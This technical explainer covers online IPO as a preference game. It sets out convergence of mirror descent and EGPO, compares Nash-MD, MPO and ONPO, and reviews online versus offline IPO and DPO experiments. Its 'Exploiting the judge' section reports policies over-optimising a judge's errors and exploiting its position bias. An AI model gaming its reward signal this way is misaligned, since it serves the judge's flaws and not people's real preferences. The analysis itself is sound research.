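Suppose training proceeds in rounds. Each round samples a large dataset from the current policy, fully minimises the IPO loss on it with π_ref held fixed, and uses the resulting policy to start the next round. The new policy is then the best response to the old one. The table shows the results for the three-response game at τ = 0.1, starting from the uniform reference. The last column shows a version that moves the log-probabilities only a quarter of the way to the best response in each round. The equilibrium is about (0.39, 0.23, 0.38).

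| Round | Full best response (A, B, C) | A quarter of the way (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.39, 0.30, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.06, 0.49 | 0.44, 0.26, 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.64 | 0.46, 0.23, 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.13, 0.74, 0.13 | 0.46, 0.20, 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.93, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.44, 0.19, 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.38, 0.21, 0.41 |

With full steps, the favourite changes from A to C to B and back to A, and the swings get larger. With quarter steps, the policy spirals in towards the equilibrium.

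### How large a step is stable

Let δ be a small displacement of the log-ratios from their equilibrium values. It changes the response probabilities by Dδ, where D = diag(π) − ππᵀ at the equilibrium policy. This changes the win probabilities by PDδ, and therefore the log-ratios of the best response by PDδ/τ. Because the changes in probability sum to zero, we can replace P with the matrix of preference margins K, where K(y, y') = p(y ≻ y') − 1/2, without affecting the result. A full round therefore multiplies the displacement by KD/τ.

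K is antisymmetric: the margin of y over y' is minus the margin of y' over y. This makes every eigenvalue of KD/τ zero or purely imaginary, so the best response rotates a displacement around the equilibrium. With three responses in a cycle, the non-zero eigenvalues are ±iω, where

ω = (sum of the three margins) × √( π(A) π(B) π(C) ) / τ

In the example, the margins are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives ω ≈ 1.65. Each full round enlarges a small displacement from the equilibrium by about 65%, so even a policy that starts very close to it moves away.

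Moving only a fraction α of the way changes the eigenvalues to 1 − α ± iαω. The displacement shrinks if

(1 − α)² + α²ω² < 1, or equivalently α < 2 / (1 + ω²)

which is about 0.535 here. In mirror descent α equals ητ, so any step size η below about 5.3 converges locally. The fastest choice is half the limit, where each step removes about 14% of the distance.

The original online IPO weights its updates by the policy's own probabilities, so it needs a separate calculation. At the learning rate that would move uniform pairs a fraction α of the way, its limit is about 0.57. With any finite number of responses, it converges if the steps are small enough, at least when it starts near the equilibrium, because the rotating part of the update, DKD/τ, is also antisymmetric and to first order doesn't push the policy away from the equilibrium.

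A smaller τ makes convergence harder, because ω is roughly proportional to 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, ω is about 16, and mirror descent must move less than 0.75% of the way to the best response per step to converge. At the best step size, cutting the distance to equilibrium tenfold takes about 1,200 steps, compared with 15 at τ = 0.1. Above τ ≈ 0.17, ω falls below 1 and even full rounds converge locally. For any number of responses and any preferences, ω is at most about 0.35/τ. Full rounds therefore also converge locally at τ = 1, which Calandriello and colleagues found best for IPO-MD on summarisation.

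### Guarantees for the average and for the last policy

Setting τ to zero removes the inward pull. The eigenvalues of a mirror-descent step become 1 ± icη, for a constant c. Their modulus exceeds 1, so the policy spirals outwards however small the step size η is. But the average of the policies visited still approaches the equilibrium. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) credits the result about averages to Freund and Schapire (1999) and the divergence of the last policy to Bailey and Piliouras (2018).

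Average-iterate convergence means that the average of the models produced during training approaches the equilibrium, while last-iterate convergence means that the latest model does. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that a guarantee about the average is of little use for language models, because it requires storing every past model. Generating a response from the average takes little compute, since it uses only one stored model picked at random. But developers want to release one model, and every individual model can be poor even if the average converges.

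Researchers usually measure a policy's distance from equilibrium by its duality gap, which is the best payoff any opponent can get against the policy minus the worst payoff the policy can get. In these symmetric games, the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's payoff exceeds 1/2. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium.

Zhou and colleagues compare the guarantees for online mirror descent (OMD), Nash-MD, their own method, EGPO, and the magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) of Wang and colleagues. They also include optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. The table gives the main entries, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. T is the number of updates and ε is the target duality gap.

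| Algorithm | Error in the regularised game | Policy covered | Steps to equilibrium without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMD | 1/T | Average | 1/ε² |
| Nash-MD | (1 − ητ)^T + η/τ | Last | No result |
| MPO | (1/(1 + ητ))^T | Last | Converges, no rate |
| ONPO | No result | Average | 1/ε |
| EGPO | (1 − ητ)^T | Last | 1/ε |

Convergence is linear when the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, as in the EGPO row. Nash-MD with a fixed step size η converges linearly only to within a term of order η/τ, because its fixed point is slightly off the equilibrium. Choosing η to suit the length of training, T, makes the total error about 1/T. The offset can be far smaller than the η/τ bound. In the three-response game with η = 1, η/τ is 10, but the KL divergence between the fixed point and the equilibrium is about 0.0002.

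### Does mirror descent converge or not?

The OMD row gives no last-iterate guarantee, yet the calculation above shows mirror descent's last policy converging near the equilibrium. In fact a theorem covers it from any starting policy with full support. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) proved it in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, for a method they call magnetic mirror descent. Each step maximises the linearised payoff minus two KL penalties, one for distance from the current policy and one for distance from a fixed "magnet", which here is π_ref. The solution is

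π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [ π_t(y) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp( η p(y ≻ π_t) ) ]^(1/(1+ητ))

Taking logarithms gives the mirror-descent update from earlier, with a step size of η/(1 + ητ) instead of η. Sokota and colleagues note this equivalence. By their Theorem 3.4, if η ≤ τ/L², the KL divergence from the current policy to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ at every step. L measures how strongly a player's payoffs respond to the opponent's policy. For a preference game, L can be set to the largest margin, which is 0.4 in the example.

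At τ = 0.1, the theorem allows η up to 0.625, which moves the log-ratios about 6% of the way to the best response. The local limit is 53.5% of the way, so the theorem's condition is about nine times stricter, but it also applies far from the equilibrium. Both limits shrink in proportion to τ² when τ is small.

The OMD and MPO rows of the table give different guarantees, although the two updates are the same when the magnet is fixed. The OMD entry probably comes from the general theory of online learning, which doesn't use the strong inward pull of the KL penalty. That theory lacks a convergence guarantee for the latest policy, but this doesn't show that the policy fails to converge. Likewise, Wang and colleagues' statement that mirror descent's latest policy cycles around the equilibrium applies to the game without the penalty. With a positive τ and small enough steps, the latest policy converges.

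### Removing the penalty

Wang and colleagues think the regularised equilibrium distorts people's real preferences, and want the equilibrium of the original game instead. Their method finds the regularised equilibrium, makes it the new magnet, and repeats. They prove that each new equilibrium is closer than the last to an equilibrium of the original game, and that the sequence converges, but they give no rate for this outer loop. In the three-response game at τ = 0.1, linearising around the unregularised equilibrium shows that each change of magnet cuts the remaining distance by nearly half. With a smaller τ, each change would cut the distance by more, but the inner problem would take longer to solve.

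ONPO drops the penalty. At each iteration, mirror descent updates the policy using the current policy's win probabilities. ONPO also uses these to predict the next iteration's win probabilities and updates in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average policy after T iterations has a duality gap of at most 4√D/T, compared with 4√D/√T for mirror descent. D is the largest possible KL divergence from the initial policy, which is log 3 for a uniform start with three responses. In that case, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.02 takes about 44,000 iterations of mirror descent or 210 of ONPO.

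These guarantees concern the average, but Zhang and colleagues release the last policy, as other developers do. They report strong benchmark results for it, including a relative improvement of 21.2% over the best baseline on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a Mistral model, but these results don't show that it is near an equilibrium. They also argue that the game needs no penalty because every update already stays close to the previous policy. That doesn't seem to follow, since many small updates can add up to a large change, and without a penalty nothing keeps the policy close to the reference.

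*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights, which uses the same kind of prediction as ONPO, can converge linearly without a penalty. The linear rate begins only after a burn-in phase.

### EGPO's two half-steps

EGPO, short for extragradient preference optimisation, keeps the penalty and changes where it measures the opponent. Each update has two half-steps. In terms of the log-ratios s_t, and omitting a constant shared by all responses, they are

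s_{t+1/2}(y) = (1 − ητ) s_t(y) + η p(y ≻ π_t)

s_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) s_t(y) + η p(y ≻ π_{t+1/2})

The first update is an ordinary mirror-descent step. The second also starts from s_t, but uses win probabilities against the policy that the first produced. Zhou and colleagues implement both as gradient steps on their generalised IPO loss with uniformly sampled pairs, changing only the opponent distribution.

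The local calculation shows why looking ahead helps. In mirror descent, the rotation adds α²ω² to the squared modulus of the eigenvalues, which pushes the policy away from the equilibrium. With EGPO's second half-step, the rotation's leading effect is to pull the policy towards the equilibrium. The next table compares the two methods in the three-response game. It gives the largest stable ητ and the number of updates needed to shrink a small displacement tenfold at the best ητ. An EGPO update takes about twice as much computation as a mirror-descent update.

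| τ | OMD: largest ητ | OMD: updates | EGPO: largest ητ | EGPO: updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.535 | 15 | 0.68 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0075 | 1,200 | 0.065 | 11 |

Theorem 1 of Zhou and colleagues gives a guarantee from any starting policy. In a game with n responses, with step size η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1),

E[ KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ] ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π_τ ‖ π_0) + 4σ² log(3n) / τ

The proof also relies on antisymmetry. For any two policies p and q, (p − q)ᵀP(p − q) = 0, so the win probabilities cancel when the proof compares the second half-step with the equilibrium at the look-ahead policy. This leaves the contraction by a factor of 1 − ητ and an error from the difference between the look-ahead policy and the final one. Small steps limit this error.

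The last term in the bound accounts for noise in the estimated win probabilities. Training converges at the same rate as without noise, but only to within this distance of the equilibrium. The guarantee is weak in practice. If each estimate averages N comparisons, σ², which measures its noise, is about 1/(4N). In the three-response game at τ = 0.1, keeping the noise term below the initial KL divergence from the equilibrium (0.028) would then require nearly 800 comparisons for each response at every half-step. The bound is probably pessimistic, because it doesn't improve with smaller steps, which normally average out noise. The theorem also assumes that the errors for different responses are independent.

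As stated, the limit on η rules out any useful step size for a language model, because n is the number of possible responses. The proof seems to use a looser bound than it needs. Zhou and colleagues bound the effect of P by its largest row sum, which can be close to n, but the inequality they need also holds with P's largest entry, which is at most 1. Substituting that value throughout allows step sizes of up to 1/(τ + 3). The noise term would still contain log n, which grows with the length of the responses.

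Their Theorem 2 extends the result to the game without the penalty. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty changes any payoff by at most τ log n, so solving the regularised game accurately with τ = ε/(4 log n) gives a policy whose duality gap in the original game is at most ε. This takes about 1/(ηε) steps, and the guarantee applies to the last policy.

### Simulated games

Zhou and colleagues tested the algorithms on games with ten responses and random preferences, using exact gradients and a separate logit for each response. EGPO's duality gap fell linearly, as the theorem predicts. Mirror descent (Online IPO 1) did about as well at larger values of τ, although their table lists a weaker guarantee for it. EGPO's advantage over the other methods was greatest at τ = 0.01, which is consistent with the local calculation. However, all the algorithms used the same step size at each τ, so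 the simulations don't compare them at their best step sizes.

The original online IPO (Online IPO 2) did not converge linearly even with exact gradients, probably because it multiplies each response's update by that response's probability. At τ = 0.01, a response whose win probability is ten points lower than another's has its odds relative to that response cut by a factor of about 22,000. Its updates are then so small that its log-ratio hardly changes. Linear convergence close to the equilibrium may therefore be too slow to see in a run of practical length.

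Nash-MD converged linearly to a larger duality gap. Zhou and colleagues think this confirms Munos and colleagues' theorem, but they gave the reference policy a fixed weight of 0.125 in the mixture. The theorem sets this weight to ητ, which was 0.0002 in the simulations at τ = 0.01. Most of the remaining gap may therefore come from the larger weight.

### The language-model experiment

The larger experiment used Google's 2-billion-parameter model gemma-2-2b-it. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on public preference data as the judge and another on instructions as the reference policy. They ran each algorithm for ten epochs on prompts from a safety dataset, with τ = 0.1 and responses of up to 64 tokens. The table gives win rates against the reference policy, along with EGPO's win rates against the two best checkpoints of every other method.

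| Algorithm | Best epoch against π_ref | Last epoch against π_ref | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO 1 (OMD) | 72.8% | 70.7% | 56–58% |
| Online IPO 2 (original) | 66.8% | 65.2% | 65–66% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 53.1% | 74% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 66.3% | 51–53% |
| EGPO | 77.4% | 75.2% | – |

EGPO and Online IPO 1 give the cleanest comparison because both sampled pairs at temperature 2 and differed mainly in the look-ahead step. EGPO won about 57% of the time against Online IPO 1. The gap between Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to their IPO formulation, but the two methods also used different samplers and training code.

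The same judge supplied the training signal and scored the results. This is a reasonable way to test how well each algorithm optimises a given set of preferences, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately call the judge's preferences the ground truth. But the scores provide no evidence about which model people would prefer or which one exploits the judge's errors most. The evaluation covered only 100 prompts, with ten responses each, so EGPO's lead of one to three points over MPO could easily be noise.

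Selecting the best checkpoints raises the reported scores, but the methods rank in the same order at the last epoch. This selection matters most for MPO, whose score stayed below 59% for six epochs, jumped to 71.9% and then fell to 66.3%.

A more basic problem is that a win rate against the reference policy doesn't measure distance from the equilibrium. In the three-response game, the equilibrium policy beats the reference only 50.6% of the time, while the best response to the reference beats it 52.4% of the time but is easier to exploit. The head-to-head results are more relevant, and there MPO beat Nash-MD, even though Nash-MD beat the reference slightly more often than MPO did. A direct test would train a new opponent against each finished model and measure how often the opponent wins. Temperature-2 sampling also only roughly approximates the uniform sampling in the theorem, so EGPO's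 success here doesn't confirm its convergence rate for language models.

### How many comparisons the game requires

Most of these convergence rates assume that the algorithm has access to exact win probabilities. In practice it has to estimate them from comparisons, and Lee and colleagues study how estimation errors affect the equilibrium. They describe each response by d numerical features and model the preference between two responses as a function of both sets of features, in a form that allows cyclic preferences. Their algorithm estimates this function from the comparisons so far and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game.

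They prove that the duality gap of this policy grows with the square of the estimation error if the game has a strongly convex penalty, such as KL. Without such a penalty, they prove only a bound proportional to the error. The three-response game shows the quadratic pattern. If the judge estimates p(C ≻ A) as 0.6 instead of 0.7, the best opponent's regularised payoff against the resulting equilibrium exceeds 1/2 by about 0.0075. Halving the judge's error reduces this excess to about 0.0017.

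Because small errors matter little, the total of these gaps over T rounds of comparisons grows only as (log T)², provided that the available responses cover every direction in feature space. The bound also contains a factor of d⁴/τ, where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, d⁴ is a trillion, so the result describes how the need for data grows but can't be used to plan a training run.

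What a regret bound implies also depends on how the paper defines regret, the total shortfall over training. Lee and colleagues compare each round's policy with the best opponent against it, so low regret means that most of the policies are close to equilibrium. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* compares all the policies with a single fixed opponent. Policies that keep cycling can have low regret under this definition, because no single opponent beats all of them.

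Horwitz and colleagues extend the extragradient method to players who consider the risk of bad outcomes as well as the average. The last policy still converges linearly, but at a rate set by τ minus a term that grows with the players' sensitivity to risk. Estimates of risk from small samples are biased, so training stops short of the equilibrium, and the gap shrinks only as the samples get larger. Horwitz and colleagues propose a second, faster update that tracks and removes the bias, leaving only sampling noise. For learning from a fixed dataset of n comparisons, they prove an error of order 1/n, the same rate as for players who consider only the average. As with EGPO, the convergence results assume a separate logit for each response.

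## Online and offline IPO in practice

A training run updates a language model's shared weights for a few tens of thousands of steps and then stops, whether or not it has converged. Online and offline IPO use the same loss but differ in which model writes the responses, and usually in whether people or a preference model compare them.

### One online training step

Calandriello and colleagues trained their summarisation model in batches of 32 prompts. At each step, the current policy generated two responses to every prompt. The loss weighted a preference for the first response by p and a preference for the second by 1 − p, where p is the preference model's estimated probability that the first is better. Each pair was used for only one update, and the updated policy then generated new pairs for the next batch.

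For the outcome in which y wins, the code uses the simplified loss mentioned earlier:

L(y, y') = −log( π(y) / π(y') ) + τ g²

where g = s(y) − s(y') is the gap between the two log-ratios. Expanding the original square and multiplying it by τ gives the same objective:

τ ( g − 1/(2τ) )² = τ g² − g + 1/(4τ)

The last term is a constant, and so is the part of the linear term that comes from π_ref. Dropping both leaves the simplified loss.

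The factor of τ rescales the gradient, but this matters much less with AdaFactor, the optimiser Calandriello and colleagues used, than with plain gradient descent, because AdaFactor divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size.

With the weights p and 1 − p, the loss for a pair is τg² − (2p − 1)g plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to g is 2τg − (2p − 1). Suppose the pair is A and B from the three-response game, with p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so g is zero and the derivative is −0.8. Gradient descent therefore widens the gap in A's favour. As the gap grows, the derivative moves towards zero, which it reaches at g = 4. Beyond that it is positive, so gradient descent narrows the gap.

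Using p as a weight is called soft labelling. If the code drew one winner at random instead, the derivative at the first step would be −1 with probability 0.9 and +1 with probability 0.1.

Always labelling the likelier response as the winner is a bigger change, because training then treats a 51–49 preference as unanimous. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also compare online and offline IPO, and both label their pairs this way. In the three-response game, these hard labels would turn the preferences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 into certainties. With a uniform reference, the equilibrium would be uniform for every τ, instead of (0.392, 0.225, 0.383) at τ = 0.1.

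### Response length

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so log π(y) is a sum over tokens. The largest target gap, 1/(2τ), therefore applies to the whole response, however long it is. At τ = 1, this gap is 0.5, which is a change of 0.01 per token when spread over a 50-token summary.

Code that averages log-probabilities over tokens trains a different objective. For a policy with one logit per response, setting the gradient of the averaged online loss to zero gives

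π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( n(y) [ p(y ≻ π)/τ + c ] )

where n(y) is the number of tokens in y and c makes the probabilities sum to 1. If every response has n tokens, this is the regularised equilibrium at strength τ/n. For 50-token responses, averaging at τ = 1 is equivalent to summing at τ = 0.02, which is a much weaker penalty.

When response lengths vary, the solution is generally not the equilibrium for any τ. Two responses with the same win probability have the same average change in log-probability per token. If that change is 0.05, a 20-token response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference, and a 100-token response about 148 times as likely. Averaging therefore exaggerates both increases and decreases in the probability of long responses.

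### The cost of fresh pairs

Offline IPO takes little compute partly because its responses never change, so the code can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once. *dpo trainer*, a third-party copy of the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, describes a setting that does this and then discards the reference model. Online training needs the reference model and a judge throughout, and has to generate two responses for every comparison, one token at a time.

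Calandriello and colleagues used 16 TPU chips for online runs and 8 for offline ones, and reported a typical speed of 20,000 steps in 24 hours. At that speed, their standard run of 30,000 steps takes 36 hours, or about 580 chip-hours online and 290 offline. Training the preference model takes additional compute.

Such a run generates 960,000 pairs, about ten times as many as the 92,820 human comparisons behind the preference model. People can't label pairs fast enough to keep up with training, so a model has to judge them. Guo and colleagues estimate that a visible change in behaviour took about 256,000 samples in a run with the DPO loss.

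The extra work in online IPO provides data about what the policy currently writes. An offline dataset reflects the model that produced it and becomes less relevant as training moves the policy away from that model. However, offline IPO can learn directly from human labels, without a preference model that could introduce further errors.

### Support in open-source libraries

Open-source tools mostly offer IPO as an option inside a DPO trainer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* works on a fixed dataset, and its documentation lists "ipo" among the available losses. Axolotl, a fine-tuning tool that relies on TRL, has deprecated its separate IPO setting in favor of DPO with the IPO loss. Both options run IPO offline.

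TRL also has online trainers. Hugging Face attributes the method in its *Online DPO Trainer* to Guo and colleagues. Its *XPO Trainer*, still in the documentation in August 2026, combines the DPO loss with a reward model and an exploration bonus.

To reproduce the method of Calandriello and colleagues, an online trainer needs both the IPO loss and a judge that compares two responses and returns a probability. A Hugging Face example for online DPO instead uses a reward model, which scores each response separately. If the higher score always wins, the preferences can't form a cycle, so the equilibrium offers no more protection than a good score-maximising method would.

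### Three comparisons from 2024

Three papers with authors at Google DeepMind compared online and offline IPO in the first half of 2024. All three found that online training did better, but they differ in how much else they changed between the two versions.

In Appendix B.1, Calandriello and colleagues vary τ for both versions and measure win rates against the supervised starting model and a model trained with reinforcement learning. The online versions won by a wide margin. The paper plots these results but does not give the numbers, and it warns that the setting "favours tremendously online methods". Training started from a model already fine-tuned to summarise, so its first samples were good enough for the judge's comparisons to be useful.

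Some of the offline deficit could also come from testing on a different kind of text from the training data. The online runs and the evaluation both used prompts from XSum, a collection of news articles, whereas the human comparisons available for offline training were of summaries from TL;DR, which consists of Reddit posts.

Guo and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2-XS ("extra small") and used the larger PaLM 2-L to judge the online pairs. They tested the IPO loss only on TL;DR, with τ = 1. Human raters preferred online IPO to offline IPO in 64.8% of comparisons, preferred offline IPO in 3.7% and called the rest ties. Average quality scores out of 5 were 3.84 for online IPO and 2.93 for offline IPO.

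These percentages match 35 wins, 17 ties and 2 losses, so there may have been only 54 comparisons. Even then, 35 wins to 2 is too lopsided to be luck. But the offline version learned from the dataset's human labels and the online version from PaLM 2-L's, so the two differed in the source of their preference labels as well as in their sampling method. Guo and colleagues also found that their online method tended to produce much longer responses, which raters often favour. They found that quality was still higher at equal lengths, but tested this only for the DPO loss.

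Tang and colleagues gave online and offline IPO the same preference information. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons, then used it in place of people, both to relabel the original dataset and to score the trained policies against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts. Offline IPO trained directly on the new labels, while online IPO used a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on those same labels. The policies also had 770 million parameters.

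They repeated this on four datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, online IPO generally had a higher win rate than offline IPO, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two.

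Two features of the design favoured offline training. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for offline training, but kept one configuration for online IPO. They had also fine-tuned the starting model on the responses in the datasets, so the offline data was close to what the policy would write at first. These two features make their result the strongest of the three, although a model judged success.

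### Coverage, the judge and the order of the data

An online run covers a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset. To test whether this explains the advantage of online training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and label from an online run, in order. Training a fresh copy of the starting model on the saved data in the original order effectively repeats the online run, and they confirmed that the two runs matched closely. They then shuffled the data and trained on it offline.

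The shuffled data had the same responses as the online run, labelled by the same judge, but training on it generally worked little better than training on the original offline dataset. Only on Chatbot Arena were the results much closer to those of the online run. Since the shuffled run had both broader coverage and access to a judge, these cannot fully explain the gap on the other tasks.

Light shuffling did not reduce performance, which fell only once the data was well out of order. Pairs can therefore be slightly stale without hurting performance, so the machines that generate responses can lag a little behind those that update the policy.

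With free logits and enough training, the order wouldn't matter, because a fixed set of pairs has a fixed squared-loss objective. The effect must come from shared weights, limited training or both. One plausible mechanism is that, as described earlier, offline IPO can let probability build up on responses outside the data. Online training can correct this once the policy starts generating those responses, but training on a shuffled dataset can't respond to what the policy currently generates.

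Tang and colleagues found part of this pattern. In every kind of run, the probability of the winning responses in the original dataset fell over time, and it fell most in offline training. They didn't trace which responses became more likely instead.

High-quality data alone didn't help much either. Tang and colleagues took a policy from the end of online training, sampled both sides of every pair from it, and had the golden model label the pairs. Offline IPO on this dataset barely improved on the starting model. This is surprising under the idealised theory, because if the online policy had been at the golden model's equilibrium, offline IPO on its samples would have returned that same policy.

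Tang and colleagues attribute the problem to responses missing from the dataset. The loss does not constrain those responses, so pairs of excellent responses provide no evidence that the starting model's usual responses are worse. Consistent with this, training worked better on pairs with at least one response from the starting model than on pairs generated only by later policies.

So coverage still matters, but only coverage of the responses the policy currently generates is useful. The quality of the judge matters too. In a related test with the DPO loss, Guo and colleagues replaced their large judge with one the size of the policy, and the online version's win rate over offline training fell from 82% to 36%.

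Tang and colleagues also found that the preference model classified pairs from the online run more accurately than the offline policy did. They doubt that this explains the gap, because offline policies that classified the original pairs better did not write better responses. But that result concerns accuracy on the original pairs, so it is weak evidence about how much the preference model's accuracy on the online pairs matters.

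Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not close it. As policies grew to as many as 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled data came closer to online performance on two of the three tasks tested, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. These results don't establish how today's much larger models would behave.

### Does the equilibrium explain the advantage?

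Online IPO also replaces a fixed opponent with one that changes as the policy does, which makes the Nash equilibrium its fixed point. The three-response game gives little evidence that targeting the equilibrium explains the higher win rates, even though the game's preferences form a strong cycle.

At τ = 0.1, offline IPO learned five different policies from the five data distributions considered earlier. The equilibrium policy wins between 48.9% and 53.4% of the time against them, including 49.9% against the policy learned from uniform data. Equilibrium limits how badly a policy can lose to a well-chosen opponent, but it does not ensure that the policy beats the offline one. A result like 35 wins to 2 is far outside this range and probably has another cause, such as a better judge or offline training that fell short of its target.

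Tang and colleagues' online policies also seem to have been far from equilibrium. If the golden model's preferences follow Bradley–Terry, a policy at equilibrium raises the probability of the better response in every pair relative to the reference. They tested this on pairs sampled from each policy, and no policy, online or offline, identified the better response significantly more often than chance. Strong preference cycles would complicate the test, since in the three-response game the equilibrium policy gets only about 27% of its own mixed pairs right. But Tang and colleagues took their result as a sign that none of the policies was close to optimal, though the online policies still beat the offline ones.

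The best online IPO model of Calandriello and colleagues, trained with τ = 1, raises a similar doubt. It beat the model trained with reinforcement learning in 79% of comparisons. At equilibrium, with summed log-probabilities, no two log-ratios can differ by more than 1, so training can multiply the reference model's odds of beating any opponent by at most e. For the IPO model to reach 79%, the reference model would already have to beat the reinforcement-learning model about 58% of the time.

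That is unlikely, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the reinforcement-learning model for its performance against the supervised model from which all the runs started. It seems more likely that online IPO moved further from the reference than the equilibrium allows. Possible causes include unfinished or imprecise optimisation, code that averages log-probabilities over tokens, and evaluation at a lower sampling temperature than training. Calandriello and colleagues took their win rates as evidence that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods. That is hard to accept for the equilibrium at τ = 1, because this win rate is so high.

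Another test by Tang and colleagues separates self-play from the benefit of on-policy data. They replaced IPO with a simpler loss, Best-of-2, which raises the log-probability of the winner and ignores the loser. When both responses come from the current policy, its expected update is

2 E_{y∼π}[ p(y ≻ π) ∇log π(y) ]

This is twice the self-play gradient without the KL penalty, so the opponent in online Best-of-2 also changes during training. Offline training on the shuffled data still matched the online run over the range of KL divergences it reached, so with this loss the policy didn't need to train against its current version at every step to do as well.

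A direct test for IPO could use the generalised loss of Zhou and colleagues, which lets the pairs and the opponent come from different policies. Two runs would both sample pairs from the current policy, but one would score them against that policy and the other against the fixed reference. Both would have fresh data and the same judge, so any difference in results would come from whether the opponent changes during training. The trained models should then be tested against opponents trained specifically to beat them, where the equilibrium policy should have an advantage.

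### Exploiting the judge

Online IPO raises the probability of responses the judge rates highly, including those it overrates. Suppose people are indifferent between a certain style of answer and ordinary answers, but the judge gives the style a 70% chance of beating an ordinary answer. Against either kind of opponent, the judge's win probability for the style is then 20 percentage points higher than for an ordinary answer, so the equilibrium multiplies the style's odds by exp(0.2/τ).

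If the reference model uses the style in one answer in 1,000, the trained policy uses it in about 0.7% of answers at τ = 0.1 and in 96% at τ = 0.02. When the penalty is weak, a small judging error can make the policy use the style in most answers, with no benefit to people.

Offline IPO would do the same if this judge had labelled its data, so online sampling doesn't cause the error. But online sampling can make the error worse, because the new samples are further from the judge's training data and may lead training to mistakes that no fixed dataset would have revealed.

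Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of over-optimisation in online IPO. As the policy moved away from the starting model, its win rate according to the golden model rose and then fell, although training was still optimising the smaller judge's preferences. The smaller judge also agreed less often with the golden model on pairs from later in training.

Neither observation proves that the policy was exploiting specific mistakes. Offline IPO showed the same rise and fall without a separate judge, presumably because it overfitted its dataset. And later pairs may be harder to judge, if both responses have improved and differ less. For a given KL divergence, online IPO still generally did better than offline IPO, as measured by the golden model.

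Tang and colleagues also report that online training easily exploited their judge's remaining bias towards one position in the prompt, so they ran the judge with the responses in both orders and compared the results. They don't describe the exploitative behaviour, and it is unclear how it would arise in online IPO, where a constant bias towards the first response cancels on average. A bias that varies with the responses' content could survive, but judging both orders wouldn't necessarily remove it.

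Over-optimisation is easier to detect when policies are evaluated with a different judge from the one used in training. Calandriello and colleagues trained policies with their own preference model and evaluated them with PaLM 2, so their win rates don't merely reflect how well the policies scored with the model used in training. But they report each method's best checkpoint, which would hide a decline later in training. Two judges can also share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and a policy that exploits it will then score well with both.

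## How online IPO differs from online and iterative DPO

Online DPO follows the same steps as online IPO but uses the DPO loss. Iterative DPO trains in rounds, each on a fixed batch of pairs that the previous round's model generated. Many versions of iterative DPO also replace the reference policy after every round, and this replacement can matter more than the choice of loss.

### One preference, two targets

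For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( τ ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) ) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

DPO treats τ s(y) as a Bradley–Terry score, where most papers write β for τ. Its loss is the negative log of the probability of the observed label under these scores. Calandriello and colleagues define the loss this way too, but their description of the code omits the "−log". This is presumably a misprint, because minimising the loss as printed would favour the losing response.

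Suppose the judge prefers y to y' with probability p, and let g be the gap s(y) − s(y'). Averaged over the possible labels, gradient descent pushes g with a force of

IPO: (2/τ) ( p − 1/2 − τg )

DPO: τ ( p − σ(τg) )

With two responses, IPO therefore converges to g = (p − 1/2)/τ and DPO to g = log(p/(1 − p))/τ. The table gives both targets at τ = 1.

| Preference p | IPO target | DPO target | DPO target divided by IPO target |
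|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | infinite | – |

If p is 0.9 and the current gap is 1, IPO narrows the gap towards 0.4, while DPO widens it towards 2.2. Starting from a uniform reference, IPO eventually gives the better response 60% of the time and DPO 90%.

The same τ therefore regularises DPO much less than IPO. When preferences are close to even, log-odds are about four times p − 1/2, so DPO needs a τ about four times as large to match IPO. This factor grows as preferences get stronger. Calandriello and colleagues tuned both online methods over τ = 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, and found that 1 worked best for IPO and 5 for DPO. With those settings, the two methods have the same target when p is about 0.86, so tuning may have removed most of the difference in scale.

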